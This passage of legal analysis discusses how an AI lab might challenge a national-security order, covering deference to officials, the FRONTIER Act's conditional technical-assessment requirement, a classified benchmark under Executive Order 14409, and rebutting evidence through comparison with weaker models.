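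Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, and a lab cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. The FRONTIER Act requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the secretary has published methods for conducting the assessment. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a secretary who publishes no methods could avoid the assessment.

A lab does not always need the secret file, because a court could have had an expert repeat Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. But a lab can make such a comparison only if officials tell it which requests worried them.
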